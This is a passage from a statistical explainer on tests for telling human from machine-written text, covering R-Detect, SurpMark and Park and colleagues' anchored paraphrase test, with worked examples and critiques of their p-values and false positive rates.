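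The tester could also use machine texts as the reference sample and flag any text that the test does not distinguish from them. But the test has little power on short texts, so this version would flag a human text just for being short. Song and colleagues flagged 17% of human passages from TruthfulQA in one run of this version and 83% in another. The human passages in both runs came from the same 817 answers, and only the machine passages under test were different, so the gap mostly reflects noise in these percentages.

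### The relative test

Song and colleagues propose keeping both reference samples and testing which is closer to the text. Their detector, R-Detect, adapts a method from *A Test of Relative Similarity For Model Selection in Generative Models* (Bounliphone, Belilovsky and colleagues, 2015) for determining which of two image generators produces images closer to real ones. R-Detect replaces the real images with the text and the generators' images with the two reference samples.

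Let $P$ be the distribution of the human reference sample, $Q$ that of the machine reference sample and $Z$ that of the text under test. The hypotheses are

$$H_0:\ \mathrm{MMD}(P,Z) \le \mathrm{MMD}(Q,Z) \qquad H_1:\ \mathrm{MMD}(P,Z) > \mathrm{MMD}(Q,Z)$$

The statistic $D$ is the estimated squared MMD between the text and the human sample, minus the estimated squared MMD between the text and the machine sample. The p-value is

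$$p = \Phi\left(-\frac{D}{\sqrt{\sigma_P^2 + \sigma_Q^2 - 2\sigma_{PQ}}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, $\sigma_P^2$ and $\sigma_Q^2$ are the variances of the two estimates, and $\sigma_{PQ}$ is their covariance. The covariance is there because both estimates use the same text. An odd sentence may increase both distances at once and leave the difference almost unchanged. Bounliphone and colleagues found that this version has more power than one that splits the shared sample in half to make the two estimates independent.

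Suppose the squared distance to the human sample is 0.30, the squared distance to the machine sample is 0.10, and the standard error (the square root in the formula) is 0.08. Then $D$ is 0.20, or 2.5 standard errors, and the p-value is 0.006. If the two distances were swapped, the p-value would be 0.994.

Comparing a text with both human and machine-generated samples can avoid false positives that would occur with a human sample alone. For example, a short human-written answer from TruthfulQA may be far from the human answers in HC3, but the test does not flag it if it is even further from ChatGPT's answers.

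However, the null hypothesis is now that the text is at least as close to the human sample as to the machine sample, not that a human wrote it. Suppose the human sample consists of chatty forum posts and the machine sample of tidy explanations by ChatGPT. A person who edits encyclopaedia articles may well write more like the machine sample. The test would then be right to reject the null hypothesis, but it would be wrong to conclude that a machine wrote the text. A significance level of 0.05 does not limit how many people are in this position.

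The formula also relies on a large-sample approximation, which Bounliphone and colleagues derive by assuming that $Z$ differs from both $P$ and $Q$. This assumption is safe for image generators, because none is perfect. In text detection, however, it excludes the clearest case of human authorship, a person who writes exactly like the human reference sample. The resulting error is probably small, because the estimated distance from the machine sample is still approximately normal and dominates the difference between the two distances.

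### R-Detect's perfect scores

On HC3 and TruthfulQA, R-Detect flagged every machine passage and no human passages. The table gives the share of human passages that each method flagged in the study by Song and colleagues. The two TruthfulQA columns come from separate runs, one with machine passages from ChatGPT and the other with passages from GPT-4.

| Method | HC3 | TruthfulQA, ChatGPT run | TruthfulQA, GPT-4 run |
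|---|---|---|---|
| MMD-MP, human reference sample | 10% | 88% | 87% |
| MMD-MP against each sample in turn, smaller p-value decides | 1% | 96% | 100% |
| Relative test, Gaussian kernel, width set to the median distance | 50% | 100% | 76% |
| Relative test, Gaussian kernel of width 1 | 82% | 98% | 92% |
| R-Detect (relative test, trained kernel) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Song and colleagues credit the relative test with the low rate of false accusations, but the third and fourth rows are relative tests too, and they did worse on familiar human text than MMD-MP with one reference sample. The trained kernel was not enough on its own either, since the MMD-MP rows use the same one. Only the relative test and the trained kernel together produced the low rate. The embeddings also helped, because they come from a model that OpenAI had trained to detect GPT-2 output, so R-Detect starts from features that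 already separate human from machine text to some extent.

The perfect scores come from what the paper calls 10×10 repetitions. Its appendix describes ten rounds of ten draws, five human and five machine, so each column includes 50 human passages. If the draws were independent, zero errors in 50 would rule out only false positive rates above 5.8%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1%, the figure some platforms aim for, would require about 3,000 human passages without an error. But the draws were not independent, because TruthfulQA has so few answers, and such short ones, that 50 passages of 512 tokens must reuse many of them. All the rounds also share one trained kernel, so the repetitions do not measure how much the results depend on its training.

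The passages seem to have been easy to classify, since Binoculars also made no errors at 512 tokens with its recommended threshold for few false positives.

Song and colleagues then raised the significance level from 0.05 to 0.9, and R-Detect's verdicts stayed the same, which they present as robustness. For a text exactly halfway between the two samples, the change should raise the chance of a flag from 5% to 90%. Since no verdict changed, every human passage must have had a p-value of at least 0.9 and every machine passage one below 0.05. Bounliphone and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations. As they gradually moved a sample from one candidate to the other, the p-value dropped quickly from 1 to 0 near the halfway point.

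On these passages, R-Detect works as a classifier that picks the nearer reference sample, and the significance level has almost no effect. Choosing a level of 0.001 does not make it safer, because a human text on the wrong side of the halfway point between the samples can also have a p-value close to zero.

R-Detect performs less well on harder material. When Song and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite five human essays, R-Detect's scores for the originals and the rewrites were closer together. They found a workable threshold, but they chose it after seeing the results. They also ran R-Detect on RAID and another benchmark, DetectRL, still taking both reference samples from HC3. On English passages of 256 tokens, AUROC ranged from 0.57 to nearly 1, depending on which models wrote the text and whether someone tampered with it, for example by adding misspellings.

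RAID's non-English texts were the clearest case of unfamiliar human writing. AUROC on four sets of 256-token passages ranged from 0.30, which is worse than chance, to 0.56. For the worst set, retraining the kernel on non-English text raised AUROC to 0.61, and also replacing the reference samples raised it to 0.95. For another set, the same two changes raised it only to 0.54. Even with a second reference sample, the tester therefore still has to find a suitable first one.

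R-Detect performed much worse when other researchers reran it. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen Shannon Divergence* reports an average AUROC of 0.68 for R-Detect on texts by nine open models, and 0.70 on texts by three commercial ones, including GPT-5-Chat. The passages were only 100 to 200 tokens long, and the researchers developed a competing detector, but rivalry is unlikely to explain a drop from 1.00 to about 0.70.

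### Pieces of one text

MMD needs several observations in each sample it compares, but a suspect text is only one observation. MMD-MP therefore treats each sentence of a paragraph as a separate observation, and R-Detect likewise compares a set of observations from the text with the two reference samples. Both tests assume that the observations are independent.

Sentences from one text share an author, a topic and an occasion, so they are not exchangeable with sentences by hundreds of people, just as one customer's reviews were not exchangeable with those of four others.

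A test that treats correlated sentences as independent produces more false positives as the text gets longer, although a longer text should make the verdict safer. Suppose the test compares average scores per sentence, the reference sample is large enough that its own noise is negligible, and any two sentences from the same text have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the average over $m$ sentences is then $1 + 0.1(m-1)$ times as large as it would be for independent sentences. For 25 sentences the factor is 3.4, and a one-sided test at the 0.05 level that ignores the correlation will wrongly reject about 19% of human texts. For 100 sentences the factor is 10.9 and the false positive rate is about 31%.

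The R-Detect experiments provide little evidence about this problem. Song and colleagues shuffled each dataset and took the first 512 tokens, so a human passage from TruthfulQA consists of dozens of answers to unrelated questions. Its sentences are much closer to independent than those of a student essay. The false positive rate of zero was therefore measured on text unlike what students submit.

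Zakharov and colleagues list dependent data as an open problem for ASK-NN and suggest reshuffling whole blocks instead of single observations. When testing a single essay, the natural block is the whole essay. A tester can rank the essay's distance from the reference sample among the distances of many human essays, as Zhou and colleagues do with their scores. This is the idea behind conformal calibration. It requires only that whole essays are exchangeable, so the sentences within an essay can depend on each other to any degree. It does not help a student whose kind of writing is missing from the reference sample.

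### A relative test on surprisal

SurpMark, the detector from *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen Shannon Divergence*, is a relative test without a kernel. Let $T$ be the table of transitions between surprisal levels for the text under test, $M$ the table for the machine reference sample and $H$ the table for the human one. The statistic is

$$\Delta = \mathrm{GJS}(M,T) - \mathrm{GJS}(H,T)$$

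and a low value means that the text is closer to the machine sample. For a reference table $A$ with $N$ tokens behind it and a text of $n$ tokens, the generalised Jensen-Shannon divergence is

$$\mathrm{GJS}(A,T) = w\,\mathrm{KL}(A\,\|\,C) + (1-w)\,\mathrm{KL}(T\,\|\,C), \qquad C = wA + (1-w)T, \qquad w = \frac{N}{N+n}$$

Ordinary Jensen-Shannon divergence is the case $w = 1/2$. The weights account for the reference sample's length, which may be hundreds of times that of the text. They also make $\Delta$, apart from sign and scale, a log-likelihood ratio between the hypothesis that the text shares a transition table with the machine sample and the hypothesis that it shares one with the human sample. This holds exactly if each surprisal level depends only on the one before it, an assumption the paper treats as an approximation.

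Transitions between surprisal levels are useful because language models return to a very predictable token right after a surprising one more often than people do. For news text by GPT-5-Chat, the transitions gave an AUROC of 0.84, while the frequencies of the levels alone gave 0.56, hardly better than chance.

Formally, SurpMark's null hypothesis is that a machine wrote the text, the reverse of R-Detect's. A significance level would then limit the share of machine texts labeled as human, but not the share of human texts labeled as machine-written. In practice, the detector uses a threshold on $\Delta$, with zero as the natural choice.

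With 300 human and 300 machine passages as reference samples, SurpMark's average AUROC was 0.91 for the nine open models and 0.78 for the three commercial ones. On news text by GPT-5-Chat, SurpMark detected 31% of machine passages at a false positive rate of 1%, while Fast-DetectGPT detected 2% at the same rate. The test set had 150 human passages, so a 1% false positive rate means that only one or two were misclassified.

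SurpMark also seems to work with reference samples from the wrong domain. On Yelp reviews, AUROC was 0.90 with other Yelp reviews as reference samples, 0.88 with stories and 0.85 with scientific abstracts. However, AUROC would stay the same if the unfamiliar reference samples shifted all reviews' scores towards the machine side by the same amount, while a threshold of zero could flag far more human reviews. It is therefore unclear from these figures whether SurpMark would avoid errors like the 88% on TruthfulQA.

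The paper itself points out another source of false accusations. If the language model that measures surprisal was trained on a human text, it may assign that text lower surprisal, making it look more machine-like. A well-known speech or an old news article could therefore be flagged even when the human reference sample matches it well.

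## Pairing human originals with machine paraphrases

A human text can look unusual just because its subject is missing from the reference sample. If every machine text is a paraphrase of a human text, both sets cover the same subjects, and the tester can compare each human text with its paraphrase.

### What pairing removes

Suppose a moderator counts the listed words in five human reviews and in a model's paraphrase of each. The counts are invented.

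| Review | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 5.8 |
| Paraphrase | 2 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 13 | 7.2 |
| Difference | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.4 |

If the moderator ignores the pairs and splits the ten counts into two groups of five, 83 of the 252 possible splits give a difference in averages of 1.4 or more, so the one-sided p-value is 0.33. The reviews differ so much from each other that this test doesn't detect the effect of paraphrasing. But every paraphrase has a higher count than its original. If paraphrasing had no effect, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. Of the 32 ways to assign signs to the five differences, only the actual one gives an average of 1.4 or more, so the p-value is 1/32, or 0.031.

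In general, let the counts in both sets have variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between a text and its partner. Over $n$ pairs, the difference between the averages has variance

$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}$$

compared with $2\sigma^2/n$ for unrelated texts. With a correlation of 0.9, 100 pairs are as informative as 1,000 unrelated texts on each side. To keep this advantage, the tester has to swap labels only within pairs, as *How do my distributions differ?* explains for permutation tests in general. Swapping the two labels in a pair flips the sign of its difference.

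With pairs, researchers also know for certain which texts a model has changed. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) studies how scientific writing has changed over time, but recent papers mix human and machine writing, and nobody recorded which is which. The researchers therefore also took 3,000 papers from 2022, had GPT-3.5 improve a paragraph from each, and checked whether the same patterns appeared.

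One drawback of pairing is that a paraphrase keeps much of what the human author decided, such as what to mention and in what order, so paired texts may differ less than human texts differ from texts that a model writes from scratch. The tester also needs the originals, which someone with a single suspect text does not have, although some detectors pair such a text with a rewrite of itself.

### The sets O, G, G′ and S

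In a study published in *Stat* in June 2025, Park and colleagues use four sets of texts. O contains the human originals. GPT-3.5 paraphrases every text in O twice, in parallel, to produce G and G′, and then paraphrases every text in G to produce S. The numbering stays the same, so text 17 in S is a paraphrase of text 17 in G, which is a paraphrase of text 17 in O.

G contains paraphrases of the texts in O, and S contains paraphrases of the texts in G. The only difference between the two pairs is that people wrote the originals in O, while a machine wrote those in G. If machine text were like human text, the gap between O and G should resemble the gap between G and S. But if GPT-3.5 has its own style, the gap between O and G should be wider, because the first paraphrase has to turn human writing into that style, while the second starts from text already in it.

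Park and colleagues liken this to comparing two sides of a triangle with corners O, G and S. They compare the side from G to O with the side from G to S. The shared corner, G, is the anchor dataset. They write $H_0(A,\{D_1,D_2\})$ for the null hypothesis that the gap between the anchor $A$ and the dataset $D_1$ equals the gap between $A$ and $D_2$.

| Null hypothesis | Gaps under comparison | Expected answer |
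|---|---|---|
| $H_0(G,\{O,S\})$ | G–O and G–S | Rejection if machine text differs from human text |
| $H_0(G,\{O,G'\})$ | G–O and G–G′ | Rejection if machine text differs from human text |
| $H_0(O,\{G,S\})$ | O–G and O–S | Rejection in any case |
| $H_0(O,\{G,G'\})$ | O–G and O–G′ | No rejection |
| $H_0(G_{0.1},\{O,G_\rho\})$ | Gap from paraphrases at temperature 0.1 to O, and to paraphrases at temperature $\rho$ | Rejection if machine text differs from human text, perhaps not at every temperature |
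| $H_0(O,\{G_{0.1},G_\rho\})$ | Gap from O to paraphrases at each of the two temperatures | None stated in advance |

The two hypotheses with O as the anchor and no change of temperature are checks on the test itself. S is two paraphrases away from O and G is one, so a test with enough power should reject $H_0(O,\{G,S\})$ even if machine text is perfectly human-like. G and G′ come from the same originals by the same procedure, so $H_0(O,\{G,G'\})$ is true, and a test at the 0.05 significance level should reject it about one time in 20.

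In the last two rows, $\rho$ is 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 or 1.5. Park and colleagues suspected that some temperatures might produce more human-like text than others. They judge the gap between machine and human text by comparing it with the gap between two sets of paraphrases generated at different temperatures.

A simple model for checking these expectations assumes that machine text is human-like and that every paraphrase moves a text one unit in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, random directions are almost at right angles, so two texts that are two steps apart are separated by about √2, or 1.41, units. G is then one unit from both O and S, as the argument requires. O is one unit from G and 1.41 from S, so the check for power also works. But G is one unit from O and 1.41 from G′, because G and G′ are separate paraphrases of O. $H_0(G,\{O,G'\})$ would therefore be false even though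 the machine writes just like a person.

Now suppose that GPT-3.5 also pushes every human text by one unit in the same direction, towards its own style. G and G′ share this push, so they are still 1.41 units apart, but G is now 1.41 units from O as well. The two gaps are equal even though machine text differs from human text. Comparing G with S avoids this problem if the second paraphrase adds no further push, because G is then 1.41 units from O and 1 unit from S. This makes $H_0(G,\{O,S\})$ the better test.

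Real paraphrases may not take a new direction each time. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a cyclic pattern in chains of paraphrases and measures how closely each text matches the one two steps before it. S is two steps from O, so if the pattern begins with the first paraphrases, S could be closer to O than the model implies. That would make $H_0(O,\{G,S\})$ a less reliable check.

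### From clusters to distances

Park and colleagues do not measure a gap by the distance between each text and its paraphrase. They compare how the texts in each dataset fall into groups, which they call the latent community structure. Hotel reviews might, for example, form one group about noise and another about breakfast. Because all the datasets share the same numbering, two groupings can be compared even if the embeddings are in different spaces. (Here one model embeds all the texts, so direct distances would have been possible too.)

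The procedure has five steps:

1. Convert every text into an embedding and shorten it by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the embeddings vary most.
2. Run K-means clustering on $D_1$ and $D_2$ separately. K-means assigns each point to the nearest of $K$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats this until the groups stop changing. Park and colleagues try every $K$ from 2 to 5.
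3. Carry the cluster labels over to the anchor dataset. If texts 1, 2 and 3 form a cluster in $D_1$, then texts 1, 2 and 3 of the anchor form a group, wherever they lie. Average the anchor points in each group to find its mapped centre.
4. Measure the distance from each anchor point to the mapped centre of its group.
5. For each text, subtract the distance under the labels from $D_2$ from the distance under the labels from $D_1$, and test whether the mean difference is zero.

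Let $A_i$ be the $i$-th anchor point and $C_k^{(j)}$ the set of text numbers in cluster $k$ of dataset $D_j$. The mapped centre is

$$c_k^{(j)} = \frac{1}{|C_k^{(j)}|}\sum_{i\in C_k^{(j)}} A_i$$

and for a text $i$ in cluster $k$, the distance is

$$d_i^{(j)} = \lVert A_i - c_k^{(j)}\rVert$$

The paired difference, written here as $\delta_i$, is

$$\delta_i = d_i^{(1)} - d_i^{(2)}$$

K-means on the anchor itself would group points to minimize the sum of squared distances. Labels from a dataset with a similar structure should therefore give shorter distances than labels that cut across the anchor's own groups. In effect, the test measures which dataset's clusters are more compact when mapped onto the anchor.

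### A worked example with six texts

Let the anchor points be 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12. The clusters in $D_1$ are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, which match the two obvious groups in the anchor. The clusters in $D_2$ are {1, 2, 4} and {3, 5, 6}, so texts 3 and 4 have swapped clusters.

Under the labels from $D_1$, the mapped centres are 1 and 11. Under those from $D_2$, they are (0 + 1 + 10)/3 = 3.67 and (2 + 11 + 12)/3 = 8.33.

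| Text | Anchor point | Distance, labels from $D_1$ | Distance, labels from $D_2$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3.67 | −2.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2.67 | −2.67 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 6.33 | −5.33 |
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 6.33 | −5.33 |
| 5 | 11 | 0 | 2.67 | −2.67 |
| 6 | 12 | 1 | 3.67 | −2.67 |

The mean difference is −3.56. Six differences have 64 possible patterns of signs. Only two of these, all negative (the observed pattern) and all positive, give a mean of at least 3.56 in absolute value. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2/64, or 0.031.

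The negative sign means that $D_1$ fits the anchor better than $D_2$ does. If the anchor were G, $D_1$ were O and $D_2$ were S, G would be closer to the human originals than to its own paraphrases, which is the opposite of what a distinctive machine style should produce. The two-sided test would still reject the null hypothesis, so the tester needs the sign of the mean difference as well as the p-value to interpret a rejection.

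### Johnson's statistic and random sign flips

Park and colleagues use a more elaborate statistic than the plain mean, which the statistician Norman Johnson proposed in 1978 for skewed data. Let $\bar\delta$ be the mean of the differences, $\hat\sigma^2$ their variance, and $\hat\mu_3$ the sum of their cubed deviations from the mean, divided by $n-1$. The statistic is

$$T = \frac{\bar\delta + \hat\mu_3\left(\dfrac{\bar\delta^2}{3\hat\sigma^4} + \dfrac{1}{6n\hat\sigma^2}\right)}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2/n}}$$

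Without the $\hat\mu_3$ term, which corrects for skewness, this is Student's $t$ statistic, the mean divided by its standard error. Sutton (1993), in *Computer-Intensive Methods for Tests about the Mean of an Asymmetrical Distribution*, confirmed that Johnson's procedure is preferable to the $t$ test for one-sided tests on skewed data, where the $t$ test can be quite inaccurate in small samples.

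The size of the correction is easier to see with the skewness $g = \hat\mu_3/\hat\sigma^3$:

$$T = t + \frac{g\,(2t^2+1)}{6\sqrt{n}}$$

The correction is large in the six-text example, where $t$ is −6.32 and $T$ is −9.88. But Park and colleagues have 32,084 hotel reviews, and with that many differences, a skewness of 1 would change a $t$ of 2 by only 0.008.

To obtain a null distribution, they multiply each difference by +1 or −1 at random, compute $T$ again, and repeat this $R$ times. The p-value should be the share of results at least as far from zero as the original:

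$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{r : |T^{(r)}| \ge |T|\}}{R+1}$$

where $T^{(r)}$ is the result of the $r$-th round of flips. The 1 in the numerator counts the original result. In the example, only the actual pattern and its mirror image reach 9.88, so Johnson's statistic gives the same p-value as the plain mean, 2/64.

Step 4 of the procedure in the preprint by Park and colleagues instead calculates the share of sign-flipped results that are *smaller* in absolute value than the original, which is the complement of a p-value. In the example, this share would be 62/64, or 0.97. Read as a p-value, it would make strong evidence against the null hypothesis look like no evidence.

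The mistake is almost certainly only in the description. Park and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for $H_0(O,\{G,S\})$ in every setting and treat them as rejections. Under step 4 as printed, the original statistic would have to be closer to zero than nearly all the sign-flipped ones in every setting, which is hardly believable. They also cite Nathaniel Helwig, whose package for the programming language R computes the same statistic. Its code counts the sign-flipped results that are at least as large as the original, plus the original itself. According to R Documentation's *Nonparametric Tests of Location Parameters*, the package draws 9,999 random sign patterns by default, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/10,000. For a sample as small as six, it tries every pattern instead.

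Sign flips also require errors that are independent and symmetric around zero (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014, *Permutation inference for the general linear model*). The symmetry requirement is awkward here because Johnson's correction is meant for asymmetric data. If the differences are skewed, flipping their signs does not give an exact test, even when their mean is zero. With thousands of independent differences this hardly matters, because dividing by the standard error makes the null distribution of $T$ nearly normal anyway.

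The lack of independence is a more serious problem, because all the distances depend on the same few centres. In the six-text example, $D_1$ and $D_2$ differ only on texts 3 and 4. Yet all six differences are negative, because exchanging those two texts moved both centres. The sign flips treat the six differences as independent, although a single exchange produced them all.

Similar errors are common in machine learning. Researchers often compare two models by cross-validation, in which they repeatedly train each model on most of the data and test it on the rest. The training sets overlap, so the results are not independent. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 97% of the 210 studies it examined used tests that ignored this dependence. In its simulations, the two most common tests had a false positive rate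 of about 19% instead of 5% after one round of cross-validation, and 77% after 30 rounds.

These percentages do not apply to clustered reviews, but a similar effect can occur there. K-means may produce different groups in G and G′ by chance, and one grouping will then fit O slightly better than the other. Every difference $\delta_i$ depends on these same two groupings, so adding more reviews makes the test more likely to reject $H_0(O,\{G,G'\})$, even though G and G′ come from the same procedure.

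A safer test of this hypothesis would randomly swap whole texts between G and G′ within each pair, rerun the clustering, and recompute the statistic. Each text and its partner are exchangeable, so this would keep the false positive rate at its intended level. Flipping the sign of $\delta_i$ is quicker, but it does not recompute the cluster centres.

### Three different null hypotheses

Park and colleagues move between three null hypotheses. The clustering null is that $D_1$ and $D_2$ have the same communities:

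$$\{C_1^{(1)},\dots,C_K^{(1)}\} = \{C_1^{(2)},\dots,C_K^{(2)}\}$$

Under the equal-gap null, $H_0(A,\{D_1,D_2\})$, both datasets are equally far from the anchor in structure. The reported p-values are for the zero-mean null, $\mathbb{E}[\delta_i] = 0$.

If the two clusterings are identical, the mapped centres are identical too, and every $\delta_i$ is zero. The clustering null therefore implies the other two nulls, but neither of them implies it.

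Suppose four hotel reviews differ in location and tone, so that their anchor points are the corners of a square with side length 1, and K-means groups them by location in $D_1$ and by tone in $D_2$. Under either grouping, the mapped centres are the midpoints of two opposite sides, and every review is 0.5 from its centre. All four differences are therefore zero and the p-value is 1, even though the two datasets group the reviews differently. The result would be the same with 10,000 reviews at each corner.

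A zero mean can also hide differences that cancel out. Suppose texts 1 to 6 have the anchor points 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, and the clusters are {1, 2, 5} and {3, 4, 6} in one dataset and {1, 3, 4} and {2, 5, 6} in the other. The differences in the texts' distances from their cluster centres (first dataset minus second) are 0, −4, 4, −4, 4 and 0. Their mean is zero, although the distance changes by 4 for four of the six texts.

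A zero mean also does not guarantee equal gaps, if "gap" refers to the whole distribution of distances. One clustering could have every anchor point at distance 2, while another has half at distance 1 and half at distance 3.

A rejection is more informative, because a nonzero mean difference cannot occur if the K-means clusters are identical. However, these clusters only estimate the underlying communities, so two datasets with the same communities can still produce different clusters, either because paraphrasing moves a few texts across a boundary or because K-means starts from different centres.

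The clustering null also does not match the question about human-like text. With G as the anchor, $D_1$ is O and $D_2$ is S, so the clustering null is that O and S have the same communities. The argument about paraphrases requires only that O and S are equally far from G, and they can be equally far from G while being far from each other. In the model with steps of one unit, human-like paraphrasing leaves O and S 1.41 units apart, so their clusters may well differ. Park and colleagues write that the equal-gap null "in essence" aligns with the clustering null, but only the equal-gap null matches their argument. Evidence that O and S have different clusters would not show that machine text is unlike human text, because two rounds of paraphrasing by a person could have the same effect.

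## What the paired experiment found and what it can support

Park and colleagues ran their anchored test on four collections of human text. The largest contains every review they could find of Manhattan hotels on one booking site between December 6, 2023 and January 17, 2024, a total of 32,084 reviews of 446 hotels. The other three consist of single sentences: 24,714 questions from Quora, 9,198 questions from the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD2, and 8,008 sentences from CNN news articles. GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased each collection at temperatures of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.5.

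Park and colleagues treat all the reviews as human, although ChatGPT had been public for a year when they began collecting them. Any machine-written reviews among the originals would make O more like G and so tend to hide a difference rather than create one.

### The counts

With four datasets, five temperatures and two to five clusters (K), there are 80 tests of each hypothesis that uses one temperature at a time. There are 64 tests of each hypothesis that compares temperature 0.1 with a higher one. The p-values in the paper give the following counts:

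| Null hypothesis | Rejections at the 0.05 level | p-values below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| $H_0(G,\{O,S\})$ | 70 of 80 | 64 |
| $H_0(G,\{O,G'\})$ | 77 of 80 | 73 |
| $H_0(O,\{G,S\})$, expected to fail | 80 of 80 | 80 |
| $H_0(O,\{G,G'\})$, expected to hold | 24 of 80 | 11 |
| $H_0(G_{0.1},\{O,G_\rho\})$ | 61 of 64 | 58 |
| $H_0(O,\{G_{0.1},G_\rho\})$ | 40 of 64 | 28 |

The first row shows the main result. The human originals and the second paraphrases usually differ in how well their clusters fit relative to G. Park and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5's text remains distinct from human text.

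The 77 rejections in the second row are weaker evidence than they seem. At a temperature of 0.1, GPT-3.5 produces much the same paraphrase twice, so G and G′ are close together whether or not the model writes like a person, and O is almost certain to be further from G than G′ is. The test rejected in all 48 cases at temperatures up to 0.7. The three exceptions came at 1.0 and 1.5, where two paraphrases of the same text differ more.

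The results also vary between datasets:

| Dataset | Texts | $H_0(G,\{O,S\})$ | $H_0(G,\{O,G'\})$ | $H_0(O,\{G,G'\})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 32,084 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Quora | 24,714 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| SQuAD2 | 9,198 | 14 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| CNN | 8,008 | 17 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

Nine of the ten failures to reject $H_0(G,\{O,S\})$ come from CNN and SQuAD2. Park and colleagues suggest that the single sentences in these datasets have a rigid, article-like style that GPT-3.5 shares. The two datasets are also the smallest, so the test has less power on them. If they had been as large as the Quora sample, with the same average differences relative to the spread, about four of the nine p-values would have fallen below 0.05, but the other five, which range from 0.57 to 0.99, would not have.

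Neither explanation accounts for the effect of K. For SQuAD2 at a temperature of 1.0, the same texts give a p-value below 0.001 with two clusters, 0.988 with three, 0.171 with four and below 0.001 with five. With five clusters, the test rejected $H_0(G,\{O,S\})$ for every dataset at every temperature, and all three CNN failures occurred with two clusters. Whether GPT-3.5 looks human-like on these sentences therefore depends on how many clusters the test uses, which is unrelated to the model.

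### Rejections where the authors expected none

$H_0(O,\{G,G'\})$ should be true, so about four of the 80 tests should reject it, but 24 do. Park and colleagues correctly write that their method accepts this hypothesis in most cases, although its 30% false positive rate is six times the intended one.

Chance does not explain this. The four tests on the same texts, one for each K, are related, so it is safer to count combinations of dataset and temperature. Eight of the 20 combinations include at least one p-value below 0.001. If the p-values were valid, we would expect this in at most 0.4% of combinations, however closely the four tests are related.

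One possible explanation is that the parallel runs were not equivalent. Park and colleagues also compared G and G′ directly with four established tests. One of these, Hotelling's test, checks whether the average difference between paired embeddings is zero, and it rejected in 16 of the 20 combinations. They take this as a sign that the established tests reject too easily. However, if the two runs used the same procedure, Hotelling's test should reject in only about one case in 20, even with 32,084 reviews, because a larger sample helps a test detect small differences without making false rejections more likely.

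Two of the other tests, the energy test and the ball test, support the same conclusion. They don't use the pairing, which should make them reject less often here, because two sets of paraphrases of the same originals are more alike than two independent samples. Yet each rejected in 15 of the 20 combinations. Something probably differed between the runs, such as the prompt or the version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI was serving.

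The other explanation is that the sign flips ignore the randomness of the clustering, which affects all the paired differences at once.

The published p-values allow a rough check of which explanation matters more. In four combinations (CNN and SQuAD2 at 0.7, CNN and Quora at 1.0), none of the four established tests detected a difference between G and G′, with all p-values above 0.29. If unequal runs were the main cause, the anchored test should rarely reject in these combinations. It rejected in 5 of 16 cases (31%), about the same rate as in the other combinations (19 of 64, or 30%). Four combinations are not many, but this suggests that the clustering is the cause and that the unequal runs add little.

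A test would reject 30% of the time if the true standard error were about 1.9 times the one it used. A reported p-value of 0.001 would then really be about 0.08. The p-values for $H_0(G,\{O,S\})$ may be off by a different amount, and many of them may be far below 0.001, so this correction does not overturn the main result. But it does mean that no individual p-value in the tables can be trusted as reported. The comparison between rows (70 rejections against 24, or 64 very small p-values against 11) is more reliable.

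The six hypotheses involve 448 anchored tests in total, and Park and colleagues report no correction for multiple testing. Such a correction would not solve the problem, because it requires each p-value to be valid.

### A small difference and a small p-value

For the hotel reviews, Park and colleagues also computed the KL divergence and the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of distances that each test compares. Both measures are small for $H_0(O,\{G,G'\})$, as expected, but they are also small for $H_0(O,\{G,S\})$, which the test rejected every time. They suggest that the two sets may be similar overall but differ when paired, which neither measure would detect because neither uses the pairing.

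This explanation doesn't work for the quantity being tested. Let $\bar d^{(1)}$ and $\bar d^{(2)}$ be the average distances under the two groupings, and $\bar\delta$ the average paired difference. Then

$$|\bar\delta| = |\bar d^{(1)} - \bar d^{(2)}| \le W$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets. The average of the differences is always the difference of the averages, with or without pairing. And turning one set into the other requires moving its values by at least the difference between their averages. If $W$ is small, the average paired difference is small too.

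Pairing changes only the standard error, which can be low enough for the test to detect a very small average. With 32,084 reviews, an average difference of just 0.02 standard deviations gives

$$t = 0.02 \times \sqrt{32{,}084} \approx 3.6$$

and a p-value of about 0.0003. If the differences were normally distributed, 50.8% of reviews would lie on one side of zero and 49.2% on the other. The test can therefore be very confident of a difference that is almost useless for classifying any one review.

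The calculation also treats the reviews as independent, but each hotel has about 72, and guests of the same hotel describe the same lifts and street noise. If the differences for reviews of the same hotel had a correlation of only 0.01, the standard error would rise by about 30%, and $t$ would fall from 3.6 to 2.7.

The distances are larger for the two hypotheses that compare human and machine text from G, particularly with two or three clusters. They are better evidence of a substantial difference than the two-sided p-values, but neither measure shows the direction of the difference. The clusters from S probably fit G *better* than those from O, but the published results do not establish this for each setting. In the SQuAD2 example, where the difference disappeared with three clusters and reappeared with five, it may have changed sign.

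Park and colleagues suggest that these distances could help choose K, by finding the value that best separates the human-machine comparison from the comparison of G with G′. That would be reasonable on a separate set of texts, but doing it on the same texts would mean choosing the setting that makes the expected result look strongest.

### Does a higher temperature make the text more human?

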